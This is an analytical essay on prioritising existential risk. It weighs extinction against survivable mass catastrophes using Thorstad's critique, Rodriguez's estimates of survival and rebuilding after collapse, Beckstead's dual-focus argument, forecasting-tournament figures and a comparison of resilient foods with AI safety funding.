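Surviving this century is worth v + V, which works out at v/r. If we remove a fraction f of this century's risk, the chance of survival rises by fr, and the gain is

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r has cancelled out. Suppose we halve a risk of 20%. The chance of survival rises by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so we gain half a century's worth of value. If we halve a risk of 2%, the chance rises by only 1 percentage point, but survival is now worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk would add just one century.

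One century is still worth a lot. If there are ten billion lives and a 20% risk per century, and $1 billion would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, as Greaves and MacAskill guess, then the money saves the equivalent of 500,000 lives at $2,000 each. That is about twice as cost-effective as malaria nets, compared with 4,000 times as cost-effective when the calculation assumed 10¹⁴ future lives. Thorstad similarly concludes that reducing existential risk may well be valuable, but perhaps not astronomically so.

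Thorstad tries several ways to restore the astronomical value. If each century is better than the last, so that the hundredth from now is worth 100v, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is still worth only 0.5v. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century at once adds about the same. What can make a big difference is the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level and stay there. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, the gain comes almost entirely from the term

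f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × (value of the safe future).

The factor (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and it shrinks quickly as N grows. Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in a present risk of 20% include the following.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
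| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Sagan and Ord hope that risk will soon fall sharply as humanity's wisdom catches up with its power. Thorstad thinks this explanation lacks detail, and doubts that familiar trends such as better international cooperation could reduce risk enough. Others expect risk to fall once humanity settles space. Colonies would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence. Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 this century, compared with a total risk of one in six.

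Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument is stronger. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so a society that allocated its resources optimally would spend more and more on safety. In his model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists worry about new technology. In practice, countries also underspend on safety, because each would rather leave the cost to others.

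Thorstad sets aside the further possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. This is a serious omission, because Greaves and MacAskill think a regime run by a superintelligence could last as long as civilisation. However, such a regime could also be an existential catastrophe.

But defenders of the ranking don't have to be confident that any of this will happen. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and that risk then drops to one in a million per century. This possibility alone adds about 160v to the expected value of the same 10% cut. This is probably the best reply to Thorstad. But it means that most of the value comes from a scenario that the person making the argument thinks is unlikely, so anyone uneasy about relying on small probabilities will be uneasy here too.

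Pessimism may also affect people's motivation. In an economic model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the risk of extinction always makes people more impatient, whereas having children can partly offset the impatience caused by their own mortality.

### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction that most people would disagree with him. They used a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, because they thought recovery would be more plausible than after Parfit's 99%. Participants ranked no catastrophe, 80% dying and 100% dying from best to worst. Those who gave the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. People who chose the second difference count as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

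The researchers also tested four variations. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the third, participants read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the fourth, they read that survival would lead to a very long future, free of war and crime and much happier than today. The table shows the percentage of participants giving the expected order who found extinction uniquely bad.

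| Sample | Basic version | Zebras | Sterility | Long-term reminder | Wonderful future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public (1,251 people) | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| US public (855) | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students (196) | 37% | not tested | not tested | not tested | 77% |
| People who put existential risk first (71) | 86% | not tested | not tested | not tested | 95% |

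Most people answered as Parfit predicted. The British result held in the US and Oxford samples, except that sterility made no statistically significant difference in the US. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term. They suggest that more people might agree with Parfit on reflection, and they found that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with him. But even with the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans disagreed, so oversight alone doesn't explain the public's answer.

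Nobody appears to have repeated the 80% comparison since then. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) did find again that most people think extinction would be bad, with 66% to 70% saying so in two American samples and one Chinese sample. But when 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In a separate experiment with 568 people, a short course in expected value reasoning made no difference to the priority they gave to preventing extinction.

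In the 2019 experiments, Schubert and colleagues gave participants different information about recovery in each version, which matters for the fifth premise. In the basic version, they said nothing about what happened after the catastrophe. The reminder described recovery as possible, and the version with the wonderful future guaranteed it. Some of the rise from 50% to 77% among the British participants may therefore be due to the guarantee. In the basic version, participants who doubted that the surviving 20% would ever rebuild also had a good reason to choose the first difference, however much they cared about future generations.

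## Whether humanity would survive and rebuild after a collapse

Whether such doubts are reasonable depends on two questions that are easy to run together. Somebody has to survive the collapse, and then the survivors' descendants have to build an industrial civilisation again. The chance of recovery is therefore

P(recovery) = P(survival) × P(rebuilding, if people survive).

Few people have studied in detail whether humanity would survive a collapse or whether the survivors would rebuild. Luisa Rodriguez, whose research the Forethought Foundation funded, has studied both questions, and she says her answers are rough.

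### Three catastrophes

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation of each of three imagined disasters. She defines collapse as nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, water, power and government, producing little or nothing for more than six months.

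| Killed at once | Still alive | Other damage | Number she expects to live on | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, for example in a pandemic | 4 billion | None | Tens of millions | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90%, for example in a nuclear war | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99%, for example in a war with nuclear and biological weapons | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | Tens of thousands | "Fairly unlikely" |

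The last column is about whether the species survives, which it could do even if almost everybody died. Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere in the first case. Lewis Dartnell, who supervised her work, and others think it likely would, because modern economies are so interconnected. If civilisation did collapse, Rodriguez expects hunger and fighting over supplies to cut the remaining four billion people to between 10 million and 100 million. The collapse could therefore kill at least 97% of the people who had survived the pandemic, though it almost certainly wouldn't end humanity.

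She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 (99.999% dead) and 8,000 (99.9999% dead), even if infrastructure and climate are intact. The war in Parfit's example, which kills 99% of people, would leave 80 million alive, a thousand times the higher figure.

Rodriguez is optimistic partly because survivors could live for a while on the food, fuel, medicine and tools that the dead leave behind. Following Dartnell, she calls this time the "grace period". Its length depends mostly on how many people share the supplies. For four billion people she estimated several months to a year, though in a later interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she said the food would last a couple of weeks at most. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest supplies would be enough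 for 50 years, so the limit would be how soon they spoil. The difference between weeks and months would matter enormously to the four billion, but it hardly affects the chance of extinction, because supplies last longer as the number of survivors falls.

During the grace period people would have to learn to feed themselves. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and Rodriguez expects more than 50 million of them to keep the land and tools they need. But people have failed to learn in time before. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for centuries, because they didn't know the local ways of hunting. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook and found nearly all the information that this and other lost expeditions had lacked. That is only mildly reassuring, and much weaker evidence than the existing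 farmers, because someone who has read how to find a seal's breathing hole may still starve before finding one.

The damage would also be uneven. In the nuclear winter models she cites, a war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10–30°C but the Southern Hemisphere by 5–10°C, so some farming could continue in Australia, New Zealand and perhaps parts of South America and Africa. The worst cooling would pass within a decade. A 2026 review of regional resilience, *No Place to Hide?*, found that no place can withstand every kind of global catastrophe, but that Australia can withstand the widest range. Even Australia would need international trade and cooperation, which a worldwide collapse would disrupt.

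Finally, repopulating the Earth would take very few survivors. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to do it, at 100 to 1,000 people. A smaller group would not necessarily die out, but harmful inherited conditions would become more common. Today's roughly ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

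This could become a problem in the third case if the 800,000 survivors lived in scattered bands of ten, because each band would be too small to last and would have to find others within a generation. If the bands were spread evenly over the Earth's land, each would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. That seems manageable, unless fear of violence or infection keeps the bands apart for decades. Rodriguez thinks the benefits of joining up would eventually bring them together.

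She spent about an hour on this question, and five to ten on whether people could live without modern food and water systems. But later work supports her conclusion. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) reviewed the academic literature on what could kill everyone in *Extinction of the human species*, and concluded that extinction is "a very high bar" even for several threats in combination. They think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but would leave humanity much less able to deal with whatever came next.

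### The odds for scattered groups

Rodriguez also used a simple calculation to show how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. If there are *n* groups of survivors, each with a probability *p* of dying out regardless of what happens to the others, the chance that they all die out is *p*ⁿ.

Suppose that eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. Then the chance of extinction is

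0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000.

If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, it is

0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45, or 45%.

Larger groups make extinction more likely in this calculation only because it gives a group of 100,000 the same 99% chance of dying out as a group of 10,000. Rodriguez finds 99% too high for either. If there are 80 groups and each has a 90% chance of dying out, the risk of extinction falls to about 1 in 5,000.

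Rodriguez acknowledges that the calculation depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent. Suppose the 800 groups live in 80 regions, with ten groups in each region that survive or die together. Then there are only 80 independent chances of survival, and the risk of extinction rises from 1 in 3,000 to 45%.

Uncertainty about how harsh the world will be has a similar effect. Suppose each group's risk of dying out is equally likely to be 99.9% or 98.1%, so the average is still 99%. In the harsher world, the chance that all 800 groups die out is 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 45%. In the milder one, it is practically zero. The overall chance of extinction is therefore about 22%, roughly 700 times the original answer.

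Distance, the loss of transport, and differences in skills and local climate would make the surviving groups' fates more independent. But a nuclear winter would affect every group to some extent, and so might the distrust left by the original disaster. The survivors might also all end up in one habitable region, where a single drought or attack could reach them all.

None of this makes extinction likely, since the 99% figure is deliberately extreme. But adding more groups to the calculation is falsely reassuring. Once there are hundreds of groups, nearly all the remaining risk comes from threats that could reach all of them, and a calculation that assumes the groups' fates are independent leaves those threats out.

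### Whether industry would return

The case that humanity would rebuild after a collapse is weaker than the case that it would survive. People have lived without industry in almost every climate, but they have industrialised from scratch only once.

"Rebuilding" here means the return of industry, however long it takes and whatever institutions or values come with it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates how long a collapse lasts from whether people can ever reverse it, and a collapse that lasts for centuries may still be reversible.

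In a second study, drafted by April 2020 and posted in 2022, Rodriguez started from the pessimistic assumption that the survivors' descendants have lost both farming and industry and live by hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return fairly easily, because several populations invented it independently after the last ice age, once the climate was warm and stable.

Whether survivors would redevelop industry is harder to judge. The Industrial Revolution began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. It may have needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonial wealth and a culture of invention, or Britain's methods may simply have spread before anyone else could invent them independently. Some historians think imperial Rome and Song dynasty China came close to industrializing during periods of rapid growth. Song China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery,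 but its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Historians disagree about whether these societies were unlucky or lacked something essential.

A second industrial revolution would also have to manage without the richest and most accessible deposits of coal and ore, which people have already dug up. Rodriguez thinks enough coal remains. A single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's entire output in 1850. That shows the coal is there, but not that people with picks and horses could dig it up and move it nearly that fast. Charcoal could replace some of the coal, and ruined cities would hold huge amounts of refined metal. In a comment on the draft, one reader raised the more serious worry that expensive energy and minerals might not just delay industry but keep the economy from ever growing faster than the population, which would leave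 people poor indefinitely. Rodriguez is much less confident that resources would last through several collapses.

The survivors' great advantage would be the knowledge preserved in books and machines. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, roughly 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Even if no survivor understood germs, crop rotation or electric generators, people could read about them and take old machines apart. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

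But people do lose skills, sometimes even when examples survive. Europeans mostly forgot how to make concrete and did not master it again until 1824, although the Pantheon's concrete dome still stood in Rome. Small populations are especially vulnerable. Most pupils become slightly less skilled than their teacher, so a craft lasts only if enough people learn it that some surpass the teacher. One group of Pacific islanders lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave their island.

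Rodriguez turned these considerations into guesses about how much faster (or slower) industry would return than it arose the first time.

| Factor | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
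| All of them multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

The fourth row affects the estimate most, and Rodriguez calls it "very speculative". She reasons that institutions and cultural habits often last for centuries. They do, but usually in societies that survive, and she is imagining people who have gone back to hunting and gathering. Without that row, the range is about 0.5 to 9 times, so recovery might take longer than the first industrialisation did.

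The second row has its own problem, because books last for centuries in dry places but not for tens of thousands of years. They could greatly speed up rebuilding if it starts soon, but a population that goes long enough without rebuilding will lose them.

### How long it might take

Rodriguez estimated that industry would take about 10,000 years to follow farming if Britain's Industrial Revolution came about when we should have expected, and about 90,000 years if it came unusually early. Dividing these figures by her estimated speed-up of 3 to 90 times gives about 100 to 3,700 years in the first case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the second. In the 2021 interview, she said it would take a couple of thousand years at most.

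Another approach is to add up how long each stage took in the past. In the Near East, farming took around 2,000 years to get from the first attempts to an established way of life. *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (Wand and Hoyer 2022) found that the growth of social complexity typically took about 2,500 years across 23 parts of the world. The shift from a pre-industrial economy to a modern one took perhaps another 500. The total is about 5,000 years, longer than Rodriguez's better case but well within her worse one.

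Past populations often bounced back quickly, but this is limited evidence for a shorter first stage. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, used radiocarbon dates from 16 regions, covering 30,000 years, as a rough index of population. They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years, and only 29 lasted more than 500 years. These were regional declines, though, and few of them resembled the loss of a whole way of life. In 86% of cases the population index was still below its earlier level when the downturn ended. Populations that had suffered frequent downturns also recovered better from later ones, which isn't encouraging for a global civilisation that has never been through a collapse.

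The 5,000-year total also applies only if each stage happens. *Homo sapiens* existed for at least 200,000 years before anyone industrialised, and spent nearly all of that time without farming. The total is an estimate of how long the process takes in good conditions, and doesn't measure how likely those conditions are.

Population could recover much sooner than industry. At 2.2% a year, the fastest the world's population has ever grown, a population grows tenfold in about a century, so 800,000 people could become eight billion in a little over 400 years. At the slower rate Rodriguez suggests for farming societies, tenfold growth takes about 240 years, and the same recovery would take nearly a thousand. But the Earth couldn't feed eight billion people without industrial farming.

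### The 97% figure

From all this Rodriguez derived a 97% to 99.99% chance that survivors would rebuild a technological civilisation. To get this range, she assumed that they would eventually overcome the obstacles, and calculated the chance that natural causes would wipe them out first.

The yearly risk comes from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). They reasoned that if natural extinction were likely in any given year, our ancestors would probably not have lasted as long as they did. At a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000, the genus *Homo* would have had only a 10% chance of surviving the roughly two million years it has existed, so the true risk is probably lower. They also calculated a much more cautious limit, using only the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, our species would have had about a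 one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long.

If rebuilding takes *t* years and the yearly risk of extinction is *r*, the chance of lasting long enough is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. With 33,000 years and a risk of 1 in 870,000, this comes to

(1 − 1/870,000)³³'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96,

or 96%, close to the bottom of Rodriguez's range. The next table includes a middle limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also give, 1 in 87,000.

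| Yearly risk of natural extinction | Rebuilding takes 1,000 years | 5,000 years | 33,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 96% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 99% | 94% | 68% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 93% | 70% | 9% |

For the bottom right-hand case, Rodriguez gives 32% instead of 9%. Her figure fits a slightly different calculation, in which the recovery time is random and averages 30,000 years, so recovery sometimes comes early. Both figures are poor odds, but this combination of the slowest recovery and the highest risk is very unlikely, because all three risks are upper limits and the highest is an extreme one.

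The risks left out of the calculation matter more. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues explicitly excluded dangers that our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear and biological weapons and human-caused climate change. If surviving weapons, or an engineered disease that never quite disappears, added a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, the chance of surviving 33,000 years would fall from 96% to 69%. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also report Seth Baum's warning that the 1 in 870,000 figure does not account for how natural threats might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. That interaction matters less for people who have already lost that civilisation, although they would still live with the pollution and altered climate it left behind.

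The calculation also assumes that permanent failure is impossible. If there were a 10% chance that depleted resources, lost skills or bad luck made industry impossible, the 96% would fall to about 87%, and more time would not raise it. Rodriguez lists several ways she might be wrong about these obstacles, but none of them is factored into the 97%.

When she posted the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably "substantially wrong" and that she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because of climate change. If warming became extreme enough to make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. A nuclear winter could starve billions but would end within about a decade. Extreme warming might leave many people alive but keep their descendants from farming for millennia, so it may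 threaten rebuilding more than survival.

### Recovering more than once

A civilisation that recovers can collapse again. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures for humanity over a thousand years, running each one 200 times. In the model, technology improves a little each year while a stock of resources shrinks. Civilisation collapses when the resources run out or when a random disaster strikes. It then loses some of its technology, lies dormant for a set period, and starts again with part of its original resources.

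In one future, "Ouroboros", civilisation starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after about 615 years. Seventy years later it restarts with 280 units, 35% of its original stock, which last another 215 years before the second collapse. In seven of the ten futures, civilisation collapsed in every run. In the worst of these seven, it was active only 38% of the time. For most of the seven, the results depended mainly on how fast a society used up its resources and how much of them it recovered after a collapse.

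This fits Rodriguez's worry that each collapse would leave less to rebuild with. But Blanco and colleagues based most of their numbers on the story of each future rather than on data, and the civilisations in their model always recover after the set delay. The model can illustrate what repeated collapse might look like, but it can't be used to estimate the probability that survivors would fail to rebuild.

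## How the chance of recovery sets the weight of a mass catastrophe

If recovery were certain, as it is in Blanco and colleagues' model, the extinction-first ranking would be easy to defend by its own standards. But mass catastrophes are probably much more likely than extinction, so even a small chance that humanity never recovers from one can overturn the ranking.

Let p₁ be the chance of a mass catastrophe over some period, p₂ the chance of an event that directly causes extinction, and u the chance that humanity never recovers from the mass catastrophe. If never recovering is about as bad for the long run as extinction, the weight of the mass catastrophe relative to extinction is

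(p₁ × u) / p₂,

and the two risks weigh the same when

u = p₂ / p₁.

Take some illustrative numbers, with p₁ at 5% and p₂ at 0.1%. The break-even value of u is then 0.1 / 5, or 2%.

| Chance of never recovering (u) | Chance of a mass catastrophe without recovery (p₁ × u) | Weight relative to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0005% | 0.005 |
| 0.5% | 0.025% | 0.25 |
| 2% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 4% | 0.2% | 2 |

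Someone who thinks recovery is 99.99% likely should give the mass catastrophe 1/200 of the weight of extinction. At 96%, the catastrophe should get twice the weight of extinction. Rodriguez's range for rebuilding after a collapse, 97% to 99.99%, includes the break-even point, where the two get equal weight.

The formula also works for damage short of permanent collapse if u is the expected share of the future's value that the catastrophe destroys. A 10% chance of losing a fifth of that value adds two percentage points to u, as much as a 2% chance of losing all of it.

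### Beckstead's case for a dual focus

In 2015 Beckstead used the same multiplication to argue against concentrating on extinction. He accepted for the sake of argument that the long-run future matters overwhelmingly, but disputed the inference that prevention should focus almost exclusively on "level 2" events, which kill everyone. He recommended a "dual focus" that also covers "level 1" events, which kill hundreds of millions.

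Beckstead argued first that for nearly every danger, level 1 events, which humanity survives, are much more likely than extinction. An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war is far more likely to kill a billion people than to kill everyone. His second point was that civilisation might not fully recover from a level 1 event. He thought full recovery significantly more likely than not, but saw no basis for confidence. The historians he consulted disagreed about how inevitable modern progress was. David Christian told him that industrialisation was more or less bound to happen once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. Joel Mokyr thought it needed an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe, without which nobody would have developed antibiotics or computers.

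Beckstead compared humanity to someone looking after a sapling who hardly knows how saplings work. If the sapling lost 40% of its branches, it might still grow into a great redwood, but its owner would have little reason to be sure. He also described how a catastrophe could damage institutions and values without ending industry. He multiplied the two probabilities and guessed that the total long-run risks from level 1 and level 2 events were in "the same rough ballpark".

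This conclusion is modest, and he gave no figures for u. It refutes the view that level 1 events can safely be ignored, but a funder can't use it to decide how to divide a budget.

Beckstead made an exception for advanced AI, where extinction may be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued that people in bunkers would probably survive a nuclear war or an engineered virus, but that a hostile superintelligence could hunt them down. He concluded that AI was more likely than other dangers to cause a full existential catastrophe instead of a "merely billions dead" one. In the formula, p₂ is close to p₁, so u would have to be very high before the lesser AI catastrophe weighed as much as extinction.

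Shulman, commenting on Beckstead's article, agreed about the total risks but pointed out that a donor needs to know what extra effort would achieve. Governments already have reasons to prevent disasters that kill millions, but mostly give no additional priority to the versions that could kill everyone. At the time there was almost no scientific literature on nuclear winter or the most extreme climate scenarios, so the best opportunities might still be at level 2.

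Suppose that u is 4%, so that the mass catastrophe in the example above has twice the weight of extinction. A grant could either cut p₁ by a thousandth, from 5% to 4.995%, or cut p₂ by a hundredth, from 0.1% to 0.099%. The first cut lowers the chance of permanent loss by 0.005 × 4% = 0.0002 percentage points, and the second lowers it by 0.001 points, five times as much.

Beckstead replied that level 1 events were in practice about as neglected as level 2 events. For instance, few people were working on engineered pandemics of either size, or on governments using advanced AI for oppression. He thought Shulman's point applied best to disaster shelters, but his own earlier research had found limited scope for improving humanity's chances with them. Shulman accepted that neglect was only one of several factors. Both were right about the principle, but Beckstead's reply depends on facts about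 spending that may have changed since 2015.

### What forecasters expect

The most detailed estimates of p₁ and p₂ come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

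The next table gives the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100, as Rose Hadshar reports them. The catastrophe figures include extinction, so the last column shows the chance of extinction divided by the chance of a catastrophe that people survive.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Break-even u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 22% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
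| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 12% |

These figures fit Beckstead's argument well, including his exception. For nuclear war or a pandemic, the survivable version would outweigh extinction if it carried about a 2% chance that humanity never recovers. For AI, that chance would have to be more than 20%. The AI experts in the tournament gave higher estimates, 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, which put the break-even point at 33%.

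The break-even point is also higher when comparing different causes. For a survivable nuclear catastrophe to weigh as much as extinction from AI, u would have to be nearly 10%. So a funder could agree with Beckstead that most of the long-run danger from nuclear war comes from wars that leave survivors, and still prioritize AI.

The threshold of 10% makes the forecasts hard to combine with estimates of recovery. A pandemic that killed one person in eight would count as a catastrophe, but it might not cause civilisation to collapse, and Rodriguez's figures for rebuilding apply only after a collapse. If one catastrophe in ten led to a collapse, and 3% of collapses were permanent, u would be 0.3%. That is well below the break-even point for nuclear war, though lasting damage to values or institutions could raise u. Ord's estimates can't substitute for p₂, because his one-in-six chance of existential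 catastrophe already includes permanent collapses.

The estimates of extinction are especially shaky. The superforecasters' estimates for individual causes add up to less than 0.5%, about half of their estimate for extinction from any cause. Across all fields, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put catastrophe at 20% and extinction at 6%, which gives a break-even u of 43%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's minds over months of argument, despite payments for persuasive arguments.

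The wording of a question can affect the answer even more than who is asked. When the institute surveyed members of the public, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered their estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. One of its employees thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible. That is plausible, but p₂ is the numerator, so any error in it changes the break-even point by the same factor.

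The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that now have answers and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. This is a reason to distrust the low AI figures from 2022. But participants' accuracy on the short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk, so the results don't show whose extinction estimates to believe.

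The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), used the same 10% threshold for catastrophe. The median expert sees a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI advances slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it advances rapidly. In the rapid case, the median expert sees a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The published results include no estimate of extinction, so they can't be used to calculate a new break-even point. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites an average forecast of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 on the prediction platform Metaculus in March 2026, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. It would be a mistake to divide one source's figure by the other's, since they come from different people answering different questions.

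### If each collapse makes the next recovery harder

Since a rebuilt civilisation could collapse in its turn, the long-run question is whether any civilisation in the series reaches lasting safety, for example by settling several planets. Let r be the chance that survivors rebuild, and k the rebuilt civilisation's chance of eventual success as a fraction of ours. Then

u = 1 − r × k.

If a rebuilt civilisation would have the same prospects as ours, k is 1 and u is just the chance of failing to rebuild. A 98% chance of rebuilding then gives a u of 2%, however many further collapses lie ahead, because our own civilisation faces the same dangers. The value of u is higher if each collapse leaves the next civilisation with fewer resources.

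Suppose every industrial civilisation has a 50% chance of reaching safety, a 10% chance of dying out and a 40% chance of collapsing. Survivors have a 98% chance of rebuilding after the first collapse, 90% after the second, 70% after the third, and no chance after the fourth. These numbers are all invented. We can work backwards from the last civilisation to find the chance that each one, or a successor, reaches safety.

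| Civilisation | Chance that survivors rebuild if it collapses | Chance that it or a successor reaches safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ours | 98% | 79% |
| After one collapse | 90% | 73% |
| After two | 70% | 64% |
| After three | 0% | 50% |

A collapse now would lower humanity's chance of reaching safety from 79% to about 72% (98% × 73%), a relative loss of 9%, even though survivors would almost certainly rebuild the first time. With the p₁ and p₂ from the first example, the mass catastrophe goes from having the same weight as extinction to having four and a half times as much.

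It is unclear whether prospects really would decline like this. Besides coal, each civilisation would probably use up phosphate for fertiliser, and much of the metal in its ruins would rust or scatter. A nuclear war that burns cities could then be worse in the long run than a pandemic with the same death toll, because it would also destroy materials that several later civilisations could have used. On the other hand, people who knew why the last civilisation fell might handle dangerous technology more carefully, and forests would regrow over a gap of a few thousand years. Nobody has data on any of this, so the model is mainly useful as a warning against assuming that a first recovery would secure humanity's future.

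### Resilient foods compared with AI safety

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, estimated the long-run loss from a catastrophe and used the estimates to compare spending on resilient foods with spending on AI safety research. Resilient foods are ones that people could produce with little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed or protein from gas-eating bacteria, and they could keep people alive through a nuclear winter. They ran a Monte Carlo model, which draws each uncertain input at random thousands of times to produce a range of results.

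They built two versions. One used a survey of researchers on global catastrophic risk, who estimated how much of humanity's potential would be lost in a full-scale nuclear war and in a sudden 10% fall in world food production. The other used the estimates of Anders Sandberg, a co-author. The table gives the averages, and multiplying each probability by the loss gives the expected loss per year.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
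|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-run loss if it happens | 42% | 7% |
| Expected long-run loss per year | 0.25% | 0.035% |
| Yearly chance of a 10% food shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-run loss if it happens | 13% | 0.03% |
| Expected long-run loss per year | 0.4% | 0.0003% |

The two versions differ by a factor of about seven on nuclear war and more than a thousand on food shortfalls, but resilient foods came out ahead of AI safety in both. The next dollar spent on resilient foods did 400 times as much long-run good as a dollar spent on AI safety in the survey version, and 100 times as much in Sandberg's. After $100 million of spending, the advantage fell to about 6 times in the survey version, with 84% confidence that resilient foods were still ahead, and to 3 or 4 times in Sandberg's, with 93% confidence.

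Much of that advantage comes from neglect, as Shulman's argument would predict. Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that each further dollar achieves less than the one before, and they counted under $1 million of earlier spending on resilient foods, compared with an expected $3 billion for AI safety.

To reverse the result for the next dollar, they had to set three inputs to pessimistic values in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. They called the conclusion robust within the model's assumptions, but they took the pessimistic values from their own ranges. For the loss from nuclear war, those ranges went no lower than about 1% in the survey version and 5% in Sandberg's. Someone with Rodriguez's more hopeful view of recovery might put the loss at 0.01%. The benefit of resilient foods is proportional to the loss they prevent, so dividing both of Sandberg's loss estimates by 100 would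 eliminate the 100-fold advantage. The loss from nuclear war would then be 0.07% of the future. After $100 million of spending, AI safety would match resilient foods even if the loss were about 2%.

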